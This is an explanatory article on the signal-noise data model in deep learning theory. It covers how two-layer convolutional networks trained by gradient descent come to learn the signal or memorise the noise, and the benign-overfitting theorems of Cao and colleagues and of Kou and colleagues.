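# The signal-noise data model in deep learning theory: what it shows about overfitting, optimisers, data augmentation and adversarial training

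## What is the signal-noise data model, and why do theorists use it?

The signal-noise data model is an artificial classification task that deep learning theorists use to study what a neural network learns from its training data. Each input has two parts: a signal, which determines the label, and noise, which is random and unrelated to the label. A network can fit its training examples by learning the signal or by memorising the noise in each example, and the task is simple enough that theorists can prove which of these happens. Later papers commonly start from the version in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022).

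### The puzzle behind the model

A classifier's training error is the share of training examples it labels wrongly, and its test error is the same share for new examples from the same source. In this literature, overfitting means fitting the training examples almost perfectly, including their accidental details. Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces a loss. The usual loss for labels y = +1 or −1 and a network output f(x) is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). It is close to zero when the output is large and has the right sign, and it grows when the sign is wrong.

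Neural networks can do well on new data even when they are flexible enough to fit random labels, whereas textbook statistics suggests that such flexible models will fit accidents in the training data and so do badly on new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With no explicit measures against overfitting, it correctly labelled every training image and 85.75% of the test images. When they replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained the same network in the same way, it again fitted every training label, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing achieves. When they corrupted only a fraction of the labels, the network still fitted all of them, including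 the wrong ones, and its test error rose steadily with that fraction.

So we can't tell from a network's size or training error whether it will generalise, meaning predict well on new data. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested how the memorising networks behave on new images. They trained 20 networks from different random starting weights on each version of the data. Networks trained on true labels largely gave the same predictions on new images. Networks trained on the same random labels gave the same predictions on the training images, but confident and conflicting predictions on new ones.

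The same thing happens outside deep learning. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) compared five learning methods on a toy task with one informative feature, 16 irrelevant ones and about 15% wrong labels. All five had a training error of 0.001. The test error of a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) was half a percentage point above the lowest achievable, while that of a single full-depth tree was 13 points above it.

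Theorists call overfitting benign when a network fits its training data almost perfectly and its test error is still close to the best possible. Overfitting is harmful when test error stays well above the best possible. Real networks often fall between these extremes. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) trained a large image network to fit data with some labels flipped. As they added examples, its test error levelled off above the best possible, and at a higher level when more labels were wrong. They call this tempered overfitting. A theory of practical networks therefore has to explain why wrong labels do only limited damage. Mallinar and colleagues also point out that many proofs of benign overfitting assume fewer training examples than input dimensions, an assumption the signal-noise model shares.

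### The data

In the definition of Cao and colleagues, an input x consists of two patches, each a vector of d numbers. A fixed vector μ, the same for the whole dataset, serves as the signal. To generate one example:

1. Draw the label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Draw a fresh noise vector ξ from a Gaussian distribution with variance σ_p² in every direction perpendicular to μ, and none along μ.
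3. Set one patch to y·μ and the other to ξ.

Positive examples contain μ and negative examples contain −μ. Theorists keep the noise perpendicular to the signal to simplify the proofs. Because the signal always determines the label, the lowest achievable test error is zero.

A Gaussian vector in d dimensions has an almost constant length, about σ_p√d, when d is large. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ_p√d), where ‖μ‖ is the length of the signal. With ‖μ‖ = 5, σ_p = 1 and d = 10,000, the SNR is 0.05, so the noise patch is twenty times as long as the signal patch. The signal's advantage is that it recurs in every example, while each noise vector occurs only once.

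The patches come from an analogy with photographs, where usually only some regions relate to the class. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) gives the example of a network that has to detect cows. Most pictures of cows also show grass, so the network might learn to detect grass and then memorise the few cows that stand in a desert. The noise patch represents an extreme case, a background that never appears twice.

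In *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization*, Zou, Cao and colleagues (2021) suggest treating inputs in the signal-noise model as the output of a network's middle layer, where earlier layers have already turned pixels into more abstract features. This is more plausible than treating them as the raw pixels of a photograph, which do not look like μ next to Gaussian noise, but it means that the data model leaves out how those earlier layers learn.

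### The network

The learner is a two-layer convolutional network. Its first layer consists of filters, each a weight vector w of d numbers. The network takes the inner product of every filter with each of the two patches separately and passes the result through an activation function, σ(z) = max(0, z)^q with q > 2. There are m positive filters, whose activations count towards the label +1, and m negative filters, whose activations count towards −1:

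F_j(x) = (1/m) · Σ_r [σ(⟨w_{j,r}, y·μ⟩) + σ(⟨w_{j,r}, ξ⟩)], for j = +1 or −1

f(x) = F_{+1}(x) − F_{−1}(x)

The sign of f(x) is the predicted label. The second layer's weights stay fixed at +1/m and −1/m, so training changes only the filters. They start at small random values, and gradient descent then reduces the average logistic loss over the n training examples. Every filter is applied to both patches, so nothing in the architecture indicates which patch holds the signal.

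The power q has a large effect on training because the slope of z^q, which is q·z^(q−1), increases with z. A filter that already points slightly towards some patch therefore receives larger updates in that direction, so small early differences in alignment grow. The same curvature makes the training problem non-convex, so the loss can have many different minima, and where training ends can depend on where and how it began.

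### Two ways to reach zero training error

A small example shows the ambiguity. Let d = 4, q = 3 and μ = (1, 0, 0, 0), and take two training examples, one with label +1 and noise (0, 2, 0, 0) and the other with label −1 and noise (0, 0, 2, 0). The network has one positive filter w and one negative filter −w, so its output is the cube of w's inner product with the first patch plus the cube of its inner product with the second.

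| Filter w | Output, example 1 (label +1) | Output, example 2 (label −1) | Output, new example (label +1, noise (0, 1, 2, −1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0), the signal | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| (0, 1, −1, 0), built from the noise | +8 | −8 | −1 |

Both filters label the training examples correctly, and scaling either one up brings the training loss arbitrarily close to zero. The first filter also labels all new examples correctly. The second filter's output doesn't depend on the signal patch, and its inner product with fresh noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it is wrong on half of new examples.

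In the general form given by Shen and colleagues, the generalising filter is a multiple of the signal, and the memorising filter is a multiple of y₁ξ₁ + y₂ξ₂ + … + yₙξₙ, the sum of all the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its own label. The memorising filter works only in high dimension, where independent random vectors are nearly perpendicular. With n = 100, d = 10,000 and σ_p = 1, its inner product with the noise of a training example contains a term of about 10,000 from that example itself, with the correct sign, and interference of typically about 1,000 from the other 99. The correct term is much larger, so the inner product has the correct sign. For a new example, only the interference remains, and its sign is random. The interference grows relative to the correct term as √(n/d), so the memorising filter stops working when there are more examples than dimensions.

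Because the network can always memorise in this way, measures of its flexibility cannot predict its test error. Shen and colleagues argue that gradient descent can reach the memorising solution on random labels, so considering only the networks it finds does not help either. A proof of good generalisation must therefore use both the training procedure and the real relation between input and label. The two-patch model makes both available to the proof, and Cao and colleagues showed that the sample size and the SNR together determine which solution gradient descent reaches.

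### Why linear models were not enough

Before this work, most proofs of benign overfitting concerned linear models, and the theory for those models is now well developed. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) shows that, when the inputs vary equally in all directions, benign overfitting needs only a large enough dimension relative to the sample size and very mild assumptions about signal strength.

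The standard bridge from linear models to networks is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. In a very wide network with a suitable starting scale, training moves each weight so little that the network stays close to its first-order approximation around the starting weights W₀:

f(W, x) ≈ f(W₀, x) + ⟨W − W₀, ∇f(W₀, x)⟩

The gradient ∇f(W₀, x) acts as a list of features of the input, fixed by the random starting weights. Training only chooses how much weight to give each feature, which is a linear problem. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) says that the NTK helps to explain why training succeeds, and that the linear theory of benign overfitting explains why a perfect fit need not ruin predictions. It adds that feature learning depends on departures from the NTK. The NTK therefore leaves a serious gap for the signal-noise question, because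 theorists want to follow how filters turn towards the signal or the noise.

Practical networks seem to depend on what the NTK regime omits. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trained a 16-layer ResNet, a common type of network, to 96.08% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The NTK version of a ResNet with the same depth but half the width reached 74.21%. *An Adaptive Tangent Feature Perspective of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the regime's central assumption, that gradients stay constant during training, typically fails in both theory and practice.

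Another difficulty is that linear problems are convex. Zou and colleagues proved that if a convex training objective includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the optimiser Adam and plain gradient descent reach the same solution. Earlier work had found linear examples in which the two methods differ, but an arbitrarily small penalty removes the difference. Theorists therefore need a non-convex model to study how the choice of optimiser changes what a network learns.

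Non-linear filters can also suppress noise in a way that fixed features cannot. In *Local Signal Adaptivity*, Karp, Winston and colleagues (2021) studied images with a sparse signal amid high-variance noise and proved that a simple convolutional network learns to threshold out the noise. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023) reports that, in the 2021 experiments, such networks far outperformed convolutional NTKs when there was a lot of background noise.

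An example shows why the non-linearity helps. Suppose the true signal contributes 1 to an input's score, and some background patches contain copies of the signal that are a tenth as strong and point to the wrong label. A linear model sums the contributions, so an input with five such copies scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and one with twenty scores 1 − 2 = −1. The signs differ, so no rescaling of the filter classifies both inputs correctly. Cubing each patch's contribution before summing gives 0.995 and 0.98, which both have the correct sign. Shen and colleagues proved a result of this kind, showing that when the data contain such misleading copies, a linear model cannot reach low test error but their non-linear network can.

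Benign overfitting is not peculiar to neural networks, and some researchers doubt that it needed a theory of them. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces it with a 150th-order polynomial whose higher-order terms carry heavier penalties. The paper also shows that a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, behaves much as the networks of Zhang and colleagues did on noisy CIFAR-10 labels. But Wilson says that representation learning, the ability to form new features during training, does set networks apart. That ability provides a better argument for the signal-noise model, because theorists can observe it in the model by following how a few filters move.

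### How the model took shape

*Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (Li, Wei and Ma, 2019) uses an early, related model. Its inputs can contain two components, one noisy but separable by a straight line, the other clean and easy to memorise but requiring a non-linear classifier. In the paper's example, 60% of inputs contain both. A network that starts with a small learning rate (step size) fits the clean component first, then learns the noisy one only from the 20% of inputs that contain it alone. With a large initial rate, it learns the noisy component from 80% of inputs, so the order in which the network learns the components affects how well it generalises.

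Allen-Zhu and Li introduced the patch structure in 2020 to study why averaging several networks improves accuracy. In their experiments, the benefit disappeared when the inputs were Gaussian or close to it, so they gave their inputs more structure. Each input has many patches, and there are several classes with two feature vectors each, just as a car can be recognised by its wheels or its headlights. Each patch that holds a feature also contains traces of other features and some Gaussian noise.

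In 2021, Zou and colleagues reduced this model to two classes and two patches to compare Adam with gradient descent. Their signal has one non-zero coordinate, and their noise is non-zero only in a small random set of coordinates. In 2022, Cao and colleagues simplified the model further, to one signal vector and one patch of dense Gaussian noise.

### Common variants

Authors add complications back according to the question they are asking.

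- Label flips. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, reverse each label with probability p, so that the best achievable test error is p instead of zero. They also let the noise overlap with the signal and use the ordinary activation max(0, z).
- Feature noise. Zou and colleagues add −αyμ, with α between 0 and 1, to the noise patch: a weak copy of the signal that points to the wrong label.
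- Rare features. Shen and colleagues replace the single signal with K different ones, some common and some found in only a few examples, like cows that face left in a collection where most face right.
- Several patches. An input can have any number of patches, typically one with a signal, one with strong noise, and a background that may contain feature noise.
- Multi-view data. Allen-Zhu and Li give each class more than one feature, any of which is enough to recognise it.
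- Structured noise. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) uses noise that differs between classes, so that a network can get some benefit even from memorising it.

Other papers keep the same data model but change the training method. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025), for example, analyses a two-layer network of the same kind trained with differentially private gradient descent, which adds random noise to the updates to protect individual training examples.

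## How can training on this data be followed step by step?

A filter may have tens of thousands of weights, but gradient descent on signal-noise data can move it only along n + 1 directions, which are the signal and the noise vector of each of the n training examples. Cao and colleagues base their proof on this fact. They describe each filter by one coefficient per direction and follow training with recurrences, which are rules that compute each coefficient's next value from the current ones. They use these recurrences to determine whether the signal or the noise coefficients grow first.

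### From the gradient to the coefficients

The derivative of the logistic loss on example i is −g_i, where

g_i = 1 / (1 + exp(y_i·f(x_i)))

This number lies between 0 and 1. It is 1/2 when the network's output is zero, and it approaches zero as the output grows large with the right sign, so examples that the network already fits well contribute little to an update. For a filter w of sign j (j = +1 for a positive filter, −1 for a negative one) and a step size η, one step of gradient descent is

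w ← w + (η/nm) · Σ_i g_i · [σ′(⟨w, y_iμ⟩)·jμ + σ′(⟨w, ξ_i⟩)·j·y_i·ξ_i]

Here σ′(z) is the slope of the activation function, which is q·z^(q−1) for positive z and zero otherwise.

Every term in the sum is a multiple of μ or of one of the ξ_i. After any number of steps, therefore, the filter still equals its starting value plus some multiple of the signal plus some multiple of each noise vector:

w = w⁽⁰⁾ + j·γ·μ/‖μ‖² + Σ_i ρ_i·ξ_i/‖ξ_i‖²

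This is the signal-noise decomposition. Each filter has its own γ and ρ_1, …, ρ_n, which all start at zero. When there are more dimensions than examples, μ and the noise vectors are linearly independent with probability one, so the coefficients are unique. Because each vector is divided by its squared length, adding j·γ·μ/‖μ‖² to a filter changes its inner product with μ by exactly j·γ. So γ measures how much the filter has learned the signal, and ρ_i measures how far it has memorised the noise of example i.

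Matching the terms of the gradient step with those of the decomposition gives the coefficient updates:

γ ← γ + (η‖μ‖²/nm) · Σ_i g_i·σ′(⟨w, y_iμ⟩)

ρ_i ← ρ_i + (η‖ξ_i‖²/nm) · j·y_i·g_i·σ′(⟨w, ξ_i⟩)

The signal appears in every example, so the update for γ sums contributions from all of them, while only example i contributes to ρ_i. Longer noise vectors partly offset this advantage, because each update is proportional to the squared length of the corresponding vector.

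The four-dimensional illustration from the previous section shows one training step in numbers. It has μ = (1, 0, 0, 0), a first example with label +1 and noise (0, 2, 0, 0), and a second with label −1 and noise (0, 0, 2, 0). Let q = 3, η = 1 and m = 1, and let the positive filter start at (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The outputs are then close to zero, so both g_i are about 1/2.

| | Signal | Noise of example 1 | Noise of example 2 |
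|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product at the start | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Coefficient after one step | γ = 0.0075 | ρ₁ = 0.12 | ρ₂ = −0.12 |
| Inner product after one step | 0.1075 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The filter is now (0.1075, 0.16, 0.04, 0.1). Its fourth weight will stay at its initial value of 0.1 throughout training because every training input is zero in that coordinate.

### Why the coefficients are easier to follow than inner products

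No term on the right-hand side of the update for γ can be negative, so γ never decreases. This holds even for a positive filter whose inner product with μ starts out negative. Negative examples, whose signal patch is −μ, activate such a filter, and the update then moves it towards μ, raising the inner product to about zero.

Each noise coefficient ρ_i also moves in only one direction. It can only rise if the label of example i matches the sign of the filter, and can only fall otherwise. A falling coefficient soon stops changing, because once the filter's inner product with ξ_i is negative, the activation function is flat and the update is zero. Negative coefficients therefore stay small, at about the size of the starting inner products plus a little interference from other examples. Cao and colleagues prove that rising coefficients never exceed 4·log(T*) in a training run of T* steps, because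 g_i shrinks exponentially as the output on example i grows.

Earlier analyses, among them those of Allen-Zhu and Li and of Zou and colleagues, followed the inner products themselves. For the signal this makes little difference, since the noise is exactly perpendicular to μ and the inner product is its starting value plus j·γ. For the noise it does matter:

⟨w, ξ_i⟩ = ⟨w⁽⁰⁾, ξ_i⟩ + ρ_i + Σ_{k≠i} ρ_k·⟨ξ_k, ξ_i⟩/‖ξ_k‖²

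The last sum collects interference from all the other examples, and its terms can have either sign. Suppose that in one step ρ_i rises slightly, while the coefficient of another example, whose noise has a small negative inner product with ξ_i, rises a lot. The filter's inner product with ξ_i can then fall even though the filter has memorised more of ξ_i. A proof that tracks inner products must rule out or bound such drops at every step. A coefficient's value at any step, by contrast, is a lower bound on its value for the rest of training.

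This convenience depends on clean labels. Kou and colleagues point out that every flipped label subtracts from the update for γ. They therefore first have to show that the g_i of different examples stay within a constant factor of each other, so that the correctly labelled majority adds more to the update than the flipped examples subtract.

### Why random noise vectors are nearly perpendicular

High dimension keeps the interference terms small. If they were large, they would still link all n noise recurrences together. The inner product of two independent noise vectors is a sum of d products, each of typical size σ_p² and equally likely to be positive or negative. Most of the sum cancels, leaving about σ_p²√d. The inner product of a noise vector with itself is a sum of d squares, which cannot cancel, so it is about σ_p²d. The ratio of the first to the second is about 1/√d. In 10,000 dimensions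 that is 1%, which corresponds to an angle of about 89.4 degrees between two independent noise vectors.

Cao and colleagues need this to hold for all pairs of training examples at once. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every squared length ‖ξ_i‖² lies between σ_p²d/2 and 3σ_p²d/2, and no two noise vectors have an inner product larger than 2σ_p²·√(d·log(4n²/δ)). The number of examples, n, appears only inside the logarithm, so the guarantee for a whole dataset is only slightly weaker than the guarantee for one pair.

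As a result, the coefficient ρ_i is a good approximation to the change in the inner product with ξ_i, and its recurrence no longer depends noticeably on the other noise coefficients. The proof can then follow n separate recurrences of the same form instead of n linked ones.

This simple proof requires a dimension d well above n², because it bounds the total interference by adding up the sizes of the terms as if none of them cancelled. This gives a total proportional to n/√d instead of the typical √(n/d). The proof also requires a lower limit on σ_0, the standard deviation of the random starting weights. When noise memorisation is the faster process, each noise vector's largest starting inner product must be clearly larger than the interference. With a smaller σ_0, interference could determine which filters grow.

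### The first stage: constant loss derivatives

The coefficients are still linked through each g_i, which depends on the network's output and hence on every coefficient of every filter. Cao and colleagues therefore divide training into two stages. In the first, the weights are so small that all outputs are near zero and each g_i stays between two positive constants. During this stage they can replace g_i by a constant in the proof, so that each recurrence contains a single unknown. The stage lasts until some coefficient reaches order one, meaning a size that does not shrink with σ_0.

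Let x be the largest inner product that any positive filter has with μ, and z the largest that any positive filter has with the noise ξ of one particular positive example. Set g_i = 1/2. About half of the examples are positive, and only these contribute to x, because −μ does not activate a filter that points towards μ. The updates become

x ← x + (ηq‖μ‖²/4m) · x^(q−1)

z ← z + (ηq‖ξ‖²/2nm) · z^(q−1)

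The starting values also differ. If every weight of a filter is Gaussian with standard deviation σ_0, its inner product with a fixed vector v is Gaussian with standard deviation σ_0‖v‖. So x starts at about σ_0‖μ‖ and z at about σ_0‖ξ‖, and taking the largest value among m filters changes these only by a logarithmic factor. A longer vector therefore has a higher starting value as well as larger steps.

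Both updates have the form x ← x + a·x^(q−1). For small steps the differential equation dx/dt = a·x^(q−1) is a good approximation. Dividing by x^(q−1) and integrating from the starting value x₀ gives

x₀^(2−q) − x^(2−q) = (q − 2)·a·t

Since q is greater than 2 and x₀ is small, the first term on the left is very large, while the second is only 1 when x reaches 1. The time to reach order one is therefore about 1/((q − 2)·a·x₀^(q−2)). Putting in the two rates and the two starting values, and leaving out numerical constants, gives

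T_signal ≈ (m/η) · σ_0^(2−q) · ‖μ‖^(−q)

T_noise ≈ (m/η) · n · σ_0^(2−q) · ‖ξ‖^(−q)

T_noise / T_signal ≈ n · (‖μ‖/‖ξ‖)^q = n·SNR^q

The signal reaches order one first if n·SNR^q is well above 1, and the noise does if it is well below 1. The time each takes depends on the q-th power of its vector's length, with two powers coming from the size of the updates and q − 2 from the starting value. The factor n appears because each noise vector occurs in only one example. The step size, the number of filters and the scale of the starting weights cancel when the two times are compared, so within the range that the proof allows, changing them speeds up or slows down both processes equally.

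Cao and colleagues give times with the same powers but extra logarithms. Part of the logarithm comes from a shortcut in their proof, which replaces x^(q−1) with the smaller x₀^(q−2)·x. The recurrence then gives exponential growth, which is slower than the true growth but easier to bound. For gradient descent without privacy noise, *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* gives the same noise time, apart from a factor due to its different activation function.

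### How a small lead becomes decisive

The recurrence shows how much small early differences in alignment grow. At each step, x grows by a fraction a·x^(q−2) of its current size, and this fraction increases with x.

With q = 2, two quantities with the same rate a would both grow exponentially, and a lead of 10% would remain 10%. With q = 3, the solution of the differential equation is x = x₀/(1 − a·x₀·t). If one quantity starts at 0.0011 and another at 0.0010, the second has reached only about 0.011 when the first reaches 1, so the ratio between them has grown from 1.1 to 92. Starting both ten times higher, at 0.011 and 0.010, gives a final ratio of only about 10, so smaller starting weights lead to a larger final gap. Growth is slow at first, and the first doubling takes about half of the total time.

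Allen-Zhu and Li turned this into a general lemma, which later papers call the tensor power method because the recurrence resembles a classical algorithm for decomposing tensors. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) restates it for two sequences with different rates. Suppose x grows by at least ηC·x^(q−1) in each step and y by at most SηC·y^(q−1). If x₀ exceeds S^(1/(q−2))·y₀ by even a slight margin, which may shrink as the dimension d grows, then y is still within a power of log d of its starting value when x reaches order one. For q = 3 the condition is that x₀ exceeds S·y₀, so if S = 3, x still reaches order one first when y₀ is less than a third of x₀.

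The argument also works in discrete steps. For q = 3, *Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning* (2022) shows that if each step adds between a·z² and A·z² to z, then z reaches a level v in about 3/(a·z₀) + (8A/a)·log₂(v/z₀) steps. When z₀ is small, the first term dominates, and it is within a factor of three of the differential equation's estimate, 1/(a·z₀). *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (2025) proves a version for two sequences with the same, possibly changing, rate. If the step size and starting values are small enough, a sequence that starts ahead by a factor of 1 + c, for some small c, reaches its target no later than the other reaches its own.

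The same thing happens among the filters, and Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to a lottery. The few filters that happen to start out best aligned with a feature grow, and the rest stay near their starting size throughout training. This is why the proofs can focus on the largest inner product over all filters, and why they need q > 2. Kou and colleagues note that with the ordinary activation max(0, z), every active filter has the same slope, so no filter outgrows the others and the proof needs a different method.

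### A worked example

The table compares noise vectors of length 2 with noise vectors of length 10, for q = 3, n = 100 and ‖μ‖ = 1. It omits constants and logarithms.

| | Signal, ‖μ‖ = 1 | Noise, ‖ξ‖ = 2 | Noise, ‖ξ‖ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting inner product, in units of σ_0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Growth rate a, in units of η/m | 1 | 4/100 = 0.04 | 100/100 = 1 |
| Time to reach order one, in units of m/(ησ_0) | 1 | 12.5 | 0.1 |

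With noise of length 2, the SNR is 0.5 and n·SNR³ = 100/8 = 12.5. The noise's inner product starts twice as large as the signal's, but its growth rate is 25 times lower, so the network learns the signal first. If σ_0 = 0.001, the signal's inner product grows from 0.001 to 1 while the noise's grows from 0.002 to about 0.0022.

With noise of length 10, the SNR is 0.1 and n·SNR³ = 100/1,000 = 0.1, so the network learns the noise first. The growth rates are equal, because the noise vector's greater length exactly offsets its appearing in only one of the hundred examples. The network learns the noise ten times faster only because the noise's inner product starts ten times higher. By the time it has grown from 0.01 to 1, the signal's inner product has grown from 0.001 to about 0.0011.

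The two times are equal when the noise has length 100^(1/3), or about 4.6. If the noise has length 10, they are equal at about 1,000 examples. With noise of length 4, raising the power q from 3 to 4 lowers the ratio from about 1.6 to about 0.4, so a steeper activation function favours the longer vector. The two-example illustration has a ratio of 2/8 = 0.25, which is consistent with its first step, where the inner product with the first noise vector rose by 60% and that with the signal rose by 7.5%.

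These figures show how the times scale and should not be taken as predictions for a particular network. Setting g_i to 1/2 and counting only the positive examples changes the ratio by a factor of two, so a ratio close to 1 does not show whether the signal or the noise is learned first. For q = 3, Cao and colleagues prove that the signal is learned first only when n·SNR³ exceeds 4,096 times several logarithmic factors and an unspecified constant, so a ratio of 12.5 is far too small for their proof to apply.

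### The second stage: the loss converges and the gap remains

Suppose the network learns the signal first. At the end of the first stage, the best filter of each sign has a γ of at least 2, and every noise coefficient is at most σ_0σ_p√d/2. The outputs are no longer close to zero, so the g_i start to fall and the proof can no longer treat them as constants. It still has to show that the training loss goes to zero and that the noise does not catch up with the signal in the meantime.

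For the loss, Cao and colleagues compare the network with a fixed reference network W*, in which every filter equals its starting value plus a large multiple of the signal, 2qm·log(2q/ε)·jμ/‖μ‖², where ε is the loss they want to reach. They prove that each step of gradient descent brings the weights W closer to this reference:

‖W⁽ᵗ⁾ − W*‖² − ‖W⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ − W*‖² ≥ (2q − 1)·η·L(W⁽ᵗ⁾) − η·ε

Here L is the average training loss. The derivation uses two properties. First, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^q, so the inner product of the weights with the output's gradient equals q times the output. Second, the logistic loss is convex in the output, though not in the weights. By the inequality, the distance to W* shrinks by a definite amount whenever the loss is well above ε. Since the squared distance cannot become negative, adding up the steps shows that the loss falls below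 ε within a number of steps proportional to m³/(η·ε·‖μ‖²), up to logarithmic factors.

The loss summed over the second stage also limits how much the noise coefficients can grow. Each step changes ρ_i by an amount proportional to g_i, which is never larger than the loss on example i. The total change in ρ_i over the stage is therefore at most the summed loss multiplied by the step size and by a slope of order (σ_0σ_p√d)^(q−1). This slope is tiny because the noise inner products are still near their starting values. Under the conditions on σ_0, the largest noise coefficient at most doubles, to σ_0σ_p√d, while the training loss falls to ε.

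How fast the signal and noise coefficients grow depends on the same loss derivatives. Once the network has fitted the training examples using the signal, those derivatives are almost zero, so the noise coefficients grow very slowly.

If the network learns the noise first, each training example has at least one filter that has memorised its noise, with ρ_i of at least 2, and the reference network contains the training noise vectors instead of the signal. The training loss again falls below ε, but γ stays at about σ_0‖μ‖ in every filter. The network therefore fits all its training examples even though its filters barely align with the signal.

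## When does a network that fits its training data perfectly still generalise?

In the two-patch model, a network that fits its training data generalises when the signal is strong enough given the number of examples and dimensions. The required strength depends heavily on the activation function. If the activation's power q is above 2, the network must learn the signal before the noise to generalise. With the ordinary ReLU activation, max(0, z), it learns both at once and can generalise from a much weaker signal, even when some training labels are wrong.

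### Two theorems for correct labels

Cao and colleagues prove one theorem for each outcome of the growth race described in the previous section. Both theorems assume correct labels and q > 2, and hold with probability at least 1 − 1/d.

In the first case, n·SNR^q exceeds 1 by a sufficiently large logarithmic factor. For any target ε, gradient descent then finds a network with training loss at most ε and test loss at most 6ε + exp(−n²). Test loss falls along with training loss because the filters have learned the signal and almost none of the noise. Standard bounds based on capacity or stability typically guarantee only that the gap between training and test loss shrinks like 1/√n.

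In the second, n·SNR^q is below 1 by a similar factor. Gradient descent still brings the training loss down to ε, but the filters memorise the noise and learn almost none of the signal, so the test loss never falls below 0.1, however small ε is.

The figure of 0.1 comes from the network's weak response to new inputs. With probability at least one half, the positive and negative filters each contribute at most 1 to the output on a new input. The output then favours the correct label by at most 1, so the loss is at least log(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.31. The average loss over all inputs is therefore at least 0.15, above the stated 0.1.

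The theorem concerns only the loss, so it does not by itself rule out a network that has such a loss but labels every new input correctly with low confidence. But the sign of the output should be close to random here, because even a filter's random starting weights respond more strongly to the noise in a new input (about σ_0σ_p√d) than the filter does to the signal (about σ_0‖μ‖).

Neither theorem applies in the band between the two conditions. Cao and colleagues draw this band as a thin strip because only logarithmic factors separate its edges, but those factors and the constants can be large for realistic sizes. The theorems also require a very high dimension d. For q = 3, d must be at least of order m⁴n⁴, which is about 10¹² for 100 examples and 10 filters of each sign.

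It is also debatable whether the first theorem describes overfitting. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, point out that the labels in this model are a deterministic function of the input, so there are no wrong labels to fit. The network reaches zero training loss by learning that function. Explaining the puzzle from the first section, where networks fit wrong labels and still do fairly well on new images, requires a model with wrong labels.

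### A threshold for wrong labels

Kou and colleagues study the variant with flipped labels and ReLU, in which the best achievable test error is the flip probability p. They prove that gradient descent brings the training loss as close to zero as desired, which means that the network also fits the flipped labels. The test error depends on one comparison:

- If n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁σ_p⁴d, the test error is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂σ_p⁴d)).
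- If n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃σ_p⁴d, the test error is at least p + 0.1.

The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ do not depend on the size of the problem. Unlike the theorems for q > 2, these results have no logarithmic gap between the two conditions, and they bound the error itself. They also hold in much lower dimensions. The dimension d must exceed n² and n‖μ‖²/σ_p², each multiplied by a constant and logarithmic factors, and the number of filters no longer has to stay below a power of d.

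Kou and colleagues prove this result by splitting the test error into p + (1 − 2p)·P, where P is the probability that the network gets the true label of a new input wrong, and bounding P from what the filters have learned. Bounds that show training error and test error are close cannot give this result, because the training error is zero and the test error is at least p.

### Where the threshold comes from

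An informal calculation gives the same condition. With ReLU, the coefficient updates from the previous section no longer depend on how large an inner product already is. The signal coefficient γ then grows in proportion to n‖μ‖², and each noise coefficient in proportion to σ_p²d. If the loss derivatives g_i are roughly equal, then, leaving out constant factors,

γ ≈ n · (‖μ‖²/(σ_p²d)) · ρ = n·SNR²·ρ

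where ρ is the typical size of the noise coefficients that grow. Kou and colleagues prove that this proportion holds, up to constants, throughout training. They show that once the noise of a training example activates a filter of the matching sign, it keeps activating that filter.

The proof requires the loss derivatives g_i to stay balanced across examples. They do, because when the network fits one example much better than another, the better-fitted example's g_i shrinks and the fit to the other catches up. If the g_i were exactly equal, the label flips would only slow the growth of γ, multiplying its rate by 1 − 2p.

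Now take a new input. Its signal patch produces a response of about γ. On its noise patch, the n memorised vectors produce only random interference, typically about ρ√(n/d). The ratio of the two responses is

n·SNR²·ρ / (ρ√(n/d)) = √n·‖μ‖² / (σ_p²√d)

The signal outweighs the noise when this ratio is above 1. Squaring both sides gives n‖μ‖⁴ > σ_p⁴d, the condition in the theorem. The exponential term also comes from this ratio. The response to fresh noise is roughly Gaussian, so the probability that it outweighs the signal falls exponentially in the square of the ratio. Longer training does not move the threshold because ρ cancels, so Kou and colleagues' error bounds hold from the time the network fits the data until the end of the period they analyse, which can be any polynomial number of steps.

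The proof that weak signals lead to high error works by shifting the noise. Call a noise vector ξ bad if the network responds more strongly to it than to the signal. When the signal is weak, there is a fixed vector v, at most 0.06σ_p long, such that at least one of ξ, −ξ, ξ + v and −ξ + v is bad, whatever ξ is. Such a short shift hardly changes a Gaussian distribution, so all four are about equally likely to be bad. Each must therefore be bad with a probability of at least about a quarter, and Kou and colleagues prove a lower bound of 0.22. A bad noise vector points to the wrong label about half of the time, which gives an excess error of about 0.1.

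### A worked example

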